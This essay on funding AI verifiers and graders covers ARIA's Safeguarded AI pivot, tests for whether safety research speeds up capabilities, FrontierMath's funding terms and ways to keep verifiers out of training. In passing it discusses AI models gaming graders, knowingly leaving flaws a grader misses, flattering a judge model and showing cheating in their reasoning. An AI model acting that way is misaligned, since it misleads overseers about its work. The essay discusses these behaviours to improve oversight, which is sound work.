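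In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on November 28, program director David Dalrymple explained why ARIA had stopped the selection. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities the award was meant to produce "to come online soon by default". He had already thought ARIA was more likely than not to choose none of the applicants. When a colleague suggested stopping immediately, he and the chief executive agreed.

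A calculation with invented dates shows how much such a forecast can matter. The award would have run until the end of 2027. If commercial models would otherwise have reached the same abilities at the end of 2030, £18 million would have bought three years of lead time, at £6 million a year. With a date of mid-2028, it would have bought six months, at a rate of £36 million a year, and with any date before the end of 2027, it would have bought no lead time.

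The decision also followed ARIA's general standard. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, that an ARIA program should seek something unlikely to be achieved without its intervention. ARIA treated the prospect that others would do the work as a reason not to fund it. That is more consistent than using replaceability only to excuse a grant's side effects.

ARIA's forecast has two weaknesses. METR's measurements mostly concern software work, so they are indirect evidence about whether a model can reason soundly about a power grid. The forecast that a capability will arrive "by default" also covers when it arrives, but not who controls it. Commercial models don't come with the independent board and security that ARIA had planned, so part of what it wanted to buy may not arrive by default.

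The published explanation doesn't mention capability side effects as a reason for the cancellation. ARIA's use of the money also suggests that they weren't the main concern. According to Ammann, the £18 million went to broadening the program's verification tools and delivering them sooner. The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents produce software, designs and models with machine-checked proofs. They include a common language for describing very different systems, a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, and software that helps people examine the specifications.

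ARIA will release these tools as open source. Dalrymple said that frontier laboratories could use them to improve their models' formal reasoning, and that a proof checker's feedback is much harder for a model to game than ordinary tests. He called this a "win-win", because models that are better at using the tools also make the tools more useful. Within a year, ARIA moved the money from research it wanted to keep largely secret to tools it hopes AI companies will train on.

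This can be consistent, because secrecy can make sense for model weights and training methods, while a proof checker is more useful if everyone can inspect and run it. Dalrymple's reasoning also depends on an economic difference. Rapid AI progress replaces the machine-learning research ARIA was going to fund, but it increases demand for tools to check what AI produces. A funder who expects fast progress should generally prefer work that becomes more valuable because of it.

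ARIA has published no estimate of how much the tools will add to capability, and some features that help overseers would help a developer just as much. Ammann wants a checker that is fast, works on many proofs at once and runs close to the model, so that agents can propose and check ideas quickly. Speed and parallel checking are also among Wei's conditions for easy training. The parts that help people find hidden assumptions in a specification seem less likely to add to capability, because they produce material for a person to consider, and not necessarily a score.

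Funding the tools is still reasonable. OpenAI and others already train models on formal proofs, so the additional capability may be modest. Critical software also needs better protection now that AI makes cyberattacks easier. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the machine-learning research as cancelled and invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will try to break each system. If these projects succeed, overseers and the public will benefit regardless of which forecast of AI progress is right.

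### Tests that researchers apply

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a detailed test in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They want safety research to improve the balance between safety and capabilities by advancing safety more than general capabilities. To check this, researchers can fill in a questionnaire on how their project might hasten general capabilities and whether it makes progress on tasks that capability researchers already study. They also state whether the project helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or helpfulness, and whether any safety gain is merely a consequence of better capabilities.

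The last question is much like the National Science Foundation's rule. The question about hastening capabilities covers work that advances capabilities as a by-product, which the rule misses. A team proposing a grader for research arguments would have to admit that the grader helps with reasoning and explain why the safety gain is larger than the capability gain.

The questionnaire is useful for identifying side effects but provides no way to weigh them. Two honest researchers could give the same answers and still disagree about whether the balance improves. "Balance" could also mean either a ratio or a difference. The correlations in *Safetywashing*, a later paper that Hendrycks also worked on, are quantitative but measure something else.

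Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, considered whether such work is just capability research in her 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She proposed taking a large model that might already know more than its supervisors about a subject such as medicine, and finding ways for them to get its best advice. A successful project would make the model more useful, and Cotra acknowledged that this could look suspiciously close to pursuing profit.

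Her answer depends on whether researchers look for a general method of supervision when an easier fix exists. In the sandwich design that Google DeepMind later used for its fact-checker, experts only judge the outcome. A company that just wanted good medical advice would have doctors do the training. Researchers who give up that shortcut learn something about a future in which no human expert is good enough.

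Cotra's test separates alignment research from ordinary product development, but not from important capability research. A company may ignore a general method while it can rely on experts, then need it badly once they become too slow or too expensive. Ye and Benton's method for getting more out of limited expert feedback, for example, would pass the test quite well despite its value to developers. The more general a supervision method is, the more easily it passes and the larger its capability side effects may be.

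Christiano's criterion is that the work should address a real alignment problem. In 2018 he defined an aligned AI system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. On this definition, a model that writes insecure code because it lacks the skill to do better has a capability problem, while one that can detect the flaw but leaves it in because the grader misses it has an alignment problem. A verifier that catches the second kind of failure addresses a problem that greater intelligence alone wouldn't fix and might make worse.

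To apply this criterion, a funder needs evidence that the model could have done better. For example, a team might show that a model finds a security hole when asked to review code but doesn't flag it when writing the same code for a reward. Such evidence can be hard to get when the model is better at the task than the people studying the model. The criterion also doesn't limit side effects, as the history of RLHF shows.

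Machine-learning papers often have to include an impact statement, a short account of the work's possible effects on society. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote one for a verifier that scores unfinished mathematical solutions. They expect no immediate harm in fields where a program can check answers, beyond the effects of making language models better and more efficient. In other fields, they warn, stronger supervision and training methods could worsen reward hacking or lead people to use more capable models where mistakes have serious consequences. They recommend more careful evaluation and human oversight before anyone extends the method to those fields.

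This statement is more candid than one that only lists benefits, but the authors gave up nothing by making it. They wrote it after building the verifier, whose implementation is publicly available, according to the paper. The statement doesn't estimate the size of any effect or name a result that would have led them to withhold the work. A funder who asked for the same text in a proposal would learn little beyond whether the applicants had thought about side effects.

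The paper's results are more informative than its statement because Gao and colleagues measured both how well their verifier finds errors and how much it improves a model in training. Most verifier projects measure only one of these. The verifier learns only from whether finished solutions were right, but it estimates the chance of success at every point in a solution. The table compares it with an older kind of reward model that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The middle column shows the improvement in locating errors, and the last column shows the improvement in a model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks after training.

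| Model | Gain in locating errors (points) | Gain after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.4 | 1.1 |

The two columns use different scales, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a meaningful safety ratio, but the rows can be compared with each other. The two Qwen models gained about the same from training, although error-finding improved more than three times as much for the smaller one. The two Llama models improved nearly equally in error-finding but gained quite different amounts from training. A verifier's usefulness for finding errors is therefore a poor predictor of its capability side effect, at least in these small models and in mathematics.

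A funder could ask applicants to run a small training experiment with an early version of their verifier and report how much the model improved, along with the usual tests of how well the verifier catches mistakes. This would cost far less than most grants, and it would give reviewers a measurement where they now have only an argument. However, the experiment would miss gains that appear only in larger models, and applicants would have some reason to train the model badly so that the gains looked small.

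### The criteria side by side

| Criterion | What it asks | Evidence that would answer it | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation's exclusion | Does safety improve mainly because ordinary performance does? | Tests that hold ordinary performance fixed | Ignores capability gains that follow from safety work |
| ARIA's decision | Will the same result soon arrive without the award? | Forecasts, progress of existing tools, laboratories' plans | Can overlook who will control the result and on what terms |
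| AISI's benchmark request | Do scores stay flat as models in general improve? | Results from many models of different sizes | Finds neglected problems, not harmless solutions |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika's balance | Does the work advance safety more than general capability? | The questionnaire, plus a training experiment | Has no common unit for the two sides |
| Cotra's answer | Does the team seek a general method where an easier fix exists? | Experiments that withhold experts from training | Favors methods that also transfer to capability work |
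| Christiano's demand | Could the model do what people want, but doesn't? | Signs that the model knows better than it acts | Sets no limit on side effects |
| Impact statement | What harm might the work do? | The authors' own account | Costs nothing and may change nothing |

The three hypothetical grants from the discussion of lead time show where these criteria conflict. The grants would fund a general rubric grader, a specification checker for critical software, and a held-out auditor of alignment research.

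The general rubric grader does worst on ARIA's question, because laboratories are already building graders like it. It also does badly on the balance test, because it would reward helpfulness and reasoning in almost any field. But the project would count as alignment research by Cotra's criterion if the team wanted to learn how non-experts can supervise a model that knows more than they do, and kept the experts out of training. A funder who used only her criterion might fund the project with the largest estimated speed-up of the three. The AISI guidance wouldn't necessarily rule it out either, because a well-designed grader is relevant to scalable oversight, feasible and useful in practice.

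The specification checker gets almost the opposite verdicts. It passes the balance test fairly easily because it is narrow, and it passes ARIA's test if nobody else would build it for another year. It also satisfies the National Science Foundation's rule, since a proof that software has a safety property is direct evidence of safety. Under Christiano's criterion, however, the checker is mainly security work, because most faulty software has nothing to do with an AI system's intentions. Cotra's answer hardly applies, because a program that checks proofs doesn't need a new method of human supervision. Someone who thinks safety money should go only to alignment would turn the checker down, but someone who wants to limit damage from any source could reasonably make it a priority.

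As described, the held-out auditor passes most of the tests. It addresses a real alignment problem if it can catch research that a model knows to be misleading, and companies have less reason to build it than to build a general grader. It is weakest on the balance test. If judging alignment arguments takes general skill, the questionnaire would flag the auditor for the same reason it flags the rubric grader. The proposal's description can't settle this, but the small training experiment could help. If training on a prototype of the auditor also made a model better at judging or writing research in unrelated fields, the auditor's low speed-up estimate would depend almost entirely on keeping it away from developers.

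## Terms of access and publication

A grant agreement is a funder's main chance to decide who gets a verifier and what they may do with it. Terms that slow developers down usually hinder overseers too, and some are hard to enforce.

### Five ways to release a verifier

Open release means publishing the code, the rubrics and any trained model. This gives every overseer access, but it does nothing to stop developers from using the verifier to train more capable models, which they can do the same day. Once developers train on the verdicts, those verdicts become weaker evidence. A license could forbid such training, but the funder would have to detect breaches inside companies' private systems, and nobody can withdraw the verifier after its release.

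A team can instead publish its results and keep the code private, so that developers have to rebuild the verifier from the description. A large laboratory has the engineers to do that, but a small auditing group may not, so this term can hinder overseers more than developers. Outsiders also have to trust the reported error rates. A funder can easily check that a team hasn't posted its code, but can do little after a leak. ARIA's cancelled award would have gone further and kept most of the ideas secret as well.

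Access for named auditors works best if the funder pays someone to host the verifier, so that auditors send in work and get verdicts back. The host can then enforce a query limit instead of relying on a promise. A training run can use hundreds of thousands of verdicts, while an audit may need a few hundred. The limit has to be low because a developer who gains access can train a cheap imitation of the verifier. In Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment, roughly 5,000 expert grades with explanations were enough to recover most of the possible gain. Restricting access also weakens oversight, because fewer people look for the verifier's flaws and auditors who aren't named can't use it.

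The holder of a private test set publishes the method and the scores but not the questions or answers. This protects the measurement but does little to slow training, as with the benchmarks Open Philanthropy asked for. An evaluator who tests a model through a company's own service also has to reveal the questions to that company. Some services promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't check this.

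A ban on using the verifier as a training reward lets a developer run it on finished work but not train with it. If developers obey the ban, it limits oversight very little, and their own safety staff can use the tool too. But it is the hardest of the five terms to enforce, a problem that mathematicians who wrote problems for a well-known benchmark have already faced.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems with exact answers that a program could check. The best models solved about 2% of them, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by a mathematician who later contributed problems. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss problems by email. Many of them assumed that no AI company would see the questions.

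OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

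Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got it only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and claimed a score of over 25%. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Those facts became public in January 2025, after a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong (Fortune, 2025).

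Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized in the discussion under that complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who the funder was and what data the funder could see. In its own statement, Epoch said it could have told contributors that some AI company was paying, but did not do so consistently. Besiroglu said there was only a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the materials. OpenAI has said it did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

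One participant in the discussion urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. A contributor to the benchmark doubted that this would help, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had complied. The first participant agreed, but thought a written promise would at least increase OpenAI's legal risk if a whistleblower exposed a breach. That seems right, and a written term requires almost nothing of a funder.

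Other participants thought that even a promise not to train on the problems did not address the main danger. A developer that can run a hard test whenever it likes can try it on many small models and keep the design changes that raise the score. The problems then influence the research without ever entering the training data. If Epoch had held the problems and tested only finished models, OpenAI would have learned how good each model was but would have had much less help improving the next one. An agreement that bars training on the problems therefore has to specify whether it also bars using them to choose between model designs, filter training data or decide when to stop a training run.

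It is unknown how much this access sped up OpenAI's research. A skeptic pointed out that the company already had a vast supply of hard problems to train on. A critic replied that excellent, difficult tests are much scarcer than training data. Another participant accepted that the benchmark might speed up progress somewhat, but guessed that informing the public about AI's abilities mattered more. The benchmark could have informed the public without OpenAI having the solutions, though it may have needed OpenAI's funding.

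Epoch says it approached several potential funders before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. An outsider in the discussion roughly estimated from Epoch's job postings that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that is about right, a philanthropist could have funded the same benchmark on better terms with a grant of ordinary size. Funding a verifier that would exist anyway can still be worthwhile if the funding changes who controls the verifier.

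In April 2025, Epoch measured o3 at about 10%, below OpenAI's figure, according to Dataconomy (2025). OpenAI had said that its higher figure came from high-compute settings, and the public version of o3 was different. The two tests also used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's case and 290 in Epoch's, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes. OpenAI's published results had also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's figure. The gap therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But because Epoch was free to run its own tests and publish the results, the public didn't have to rely on OpenAI's numbers alone.

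Epoch later negotiated stricter terms for Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI also funded. Two of the problems are public. Of the other 48, OpenAI has 28 with their solutions, and Epoch withholds the remaining 20 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Withholding the problems too is better than withholding only the solutions, because a developer that has the problems can work out the solutions itself.

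The split also provides a crude test for leaks. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the problems withheld from OpenAI (25%) and three of those OpenAI had (about 11%) at least once. If OpenAI had trained on its copies, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. This is only mild reassurance, because the model solved just eight problems in total and the two sets may not be equally hard.

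OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the original benchmark. Epoch changed the terms more thoroughly for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems supported by a grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Each problem has a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one yet. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for the pilot version, anyone can buy access to the verifiers on the same terms, and no buyer can get exclusive access. Buyers who solve a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who proposed it.

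Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* lists OpenAI as the only buyer as of July 2026, but Epoch alone owns the benchmark. Equal terms have not yet led to equal access, and a fee that OpenAI can easily afford may keep out a small auditing group. A funder could pay for auditors' access as part of the grant.

Regardless of the contract, the capability side effect is probably small here, because a verifier can train a model only on problems that the model sometimes solves, and models almost never solve these. When a model solves one, Epoch retires it. Training on the easier variants with known solutions, which Epoch uses to test the verifiers, could be more productive.

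### From Epoch to Mechanize

Terms of access can control how a verifier is used, but not what its builders do next. In April 2025, Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch, announced Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories. Building tests and building training environments take much the same skill, designing tasks that are hard to solve and easy to grade.

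Mechanize's founders were open about wanting to speed up automation. *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that a lack of realistic environments will soon hold back RLVR, and describes removing this bottleneck as the company's immediate goal. Its long-term aim is to automate all work. In its launch statement, Mechanize said it expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary labor rather than from "geniuses in a data center". It estimated the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year and predicted that automation would bring explosive growth and higher living standards. Someone who holds these views would see a capability gain as a benefit, not a side effect to limit.

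*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Another critic thought the new company all but confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into capability work. Some also asked whether donors who supported Epoch for safety reasons would have done so if they had known where its staff would go. Defenders replied that the founders had publicly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, and that Epoch's job was to study AI progress, not to take a side on safety.

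Elmore's charge depends on what the founders owed people who disagreed with them, which a funder doesn't have to settle. The claim about Epoch's research is harder to support, because nobody has shown that Mechanize used Epoch's problems or code, and other companies were already selling environments. But the skills were clearly valuable. In August 2026, Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion in a deal for the company, which had about 35 employees, according to unnamed people cited by Business Insider and relayed in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). By September, Google had completed a deal to hire the company's staff, and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026).

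A funder can require that a team not sell the verifier itself, and can ask about the team's other clients and commercial plans. It can't realistically stop people from using what they learned in a later job. Some people who learn to build excellent graders through a grant may later build them for laboratories, and an estimate of the grant's side effects should include that chance.

### Holding a verifier out of training

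Training against a verifier can make its verdicts less trustworthy, so a funder may want to pay for a verifier that developers never train against. The grant agreement then has to specify who holds it, how often anyone may use it and when to replace it.

A developer shouldn't hold the verifier that judges its models, and a grant recipient that also sells training environments to laboratories is a poor choice too. An independent evaluator or a government institute is a better choice, as long as it can publish results without the developer's permission. Epoch could publish FrontierMath scores without permission, but not the facts about its funder, and that restriction did most of the damage to its reputation.

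The limit on use matters because a developer can learn from a held-out verifier without training on it. Suppose a developer has several equally good versions of a model and keeps whichever scores highest on a private test. Each version would get half of all such questions right in the long run. On a test of n questions, chance alone moves a score by a typical amount of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

This is 5 percentage points for 100 questions and about 1.6 for 1,000. Picking the highest score picks out good luck, so the winning score overstates the model's ability. If the versions' lucky and unlucky questions are unrelated, the average overstatement in percentage points is:

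| Versions tested | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 3.6 |

Real versions of one model tend to fail the same questions, so the true figures would be lower. Even so, a small test becomes unreliable once the developer has seen many results from it. The safest term allows one test per finished model, after the developer has made its training choices. The holder can also report only whether the model passed a threshold, which gives the developer less information than a score, and much less than a list of the questions the model got wrong. Under these terms, the developer's safety team learns less about what to fix, so a funder may want to pay for a second, open verifier for that purpose.

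The holder should replace the test when its allowance of looks runs out, when the questions leak, when models do much better on questions a developer has seen than on those it hasn't, or when scores get close to the maximum. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro's 13% was a record in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 the best models were scoring around 90%, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*. A grant that pays for one held-out test and no successor may therefore provide only a year or so of useful measurement. If the verifier is a language model acting as judge, the holder also needs a different judge, because a model that has learned to flatter the old one can flatter it on new questions too.

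Developers can also separate training from monitoring within their own systems. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see a model's chain of thought during training, which fits METR's explanation of why GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning showed such open signs of cheating. This applies the idea of a held-out verifier to part of the model's output instead of a set of questions. However, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim, and a model could still learn habits from its graded answers that carry over into its reasoning.

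### The case for openness

All these restrictions are justified only if the benefit of keeping a verifier from developers outweighs the burden on everyone else. After the FrontierMath dispute, Ericson (2025), a member of the Lean community, suggested in *Open open benchmarks* that the community build mathematics benchmarks free of confidentiality and non-compete agreements, though he admitted there was no money in it.

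The strongest reason for openness is that outsiders can find mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update addressed errors in 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. By then the benchmark had been in use for a year and a half, and only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public. If the problems had been public, thousands of mathematicians might have found many of the errors sooner. But Epoch found them without publishing the problems, so a funder who wants secrecy can get some of the same benefit by paying for regular reviews.

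Secrecy can also leave the best verifiers with the laboratories. FrontierMath's restrictions kept the problems from rival companies, academics and auditors, but not from OpenAI, the developer best placed to use them. A funder who withholds a grader may get a similar result, because a large laboratory can build its own while an outside auditor goes without.

This argument for publication is most convincing for proof checkers and narrow tests of conduct. Laboratories can already get good proof checkers for free, and public scrutiny makes a checker more trustworthy. The argument is weaker for a general grader of research, because publishing one could give many developers a reward signal they lack and show models which of the grader's mistakes to exploit. For such a grader, a funder could publish the design and measured error rates, give auditors hosted access, and release each version in full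 once its replacement is ready. Outsiders could then check old verdicts, but developers could also train on the somewhat outdated grader.
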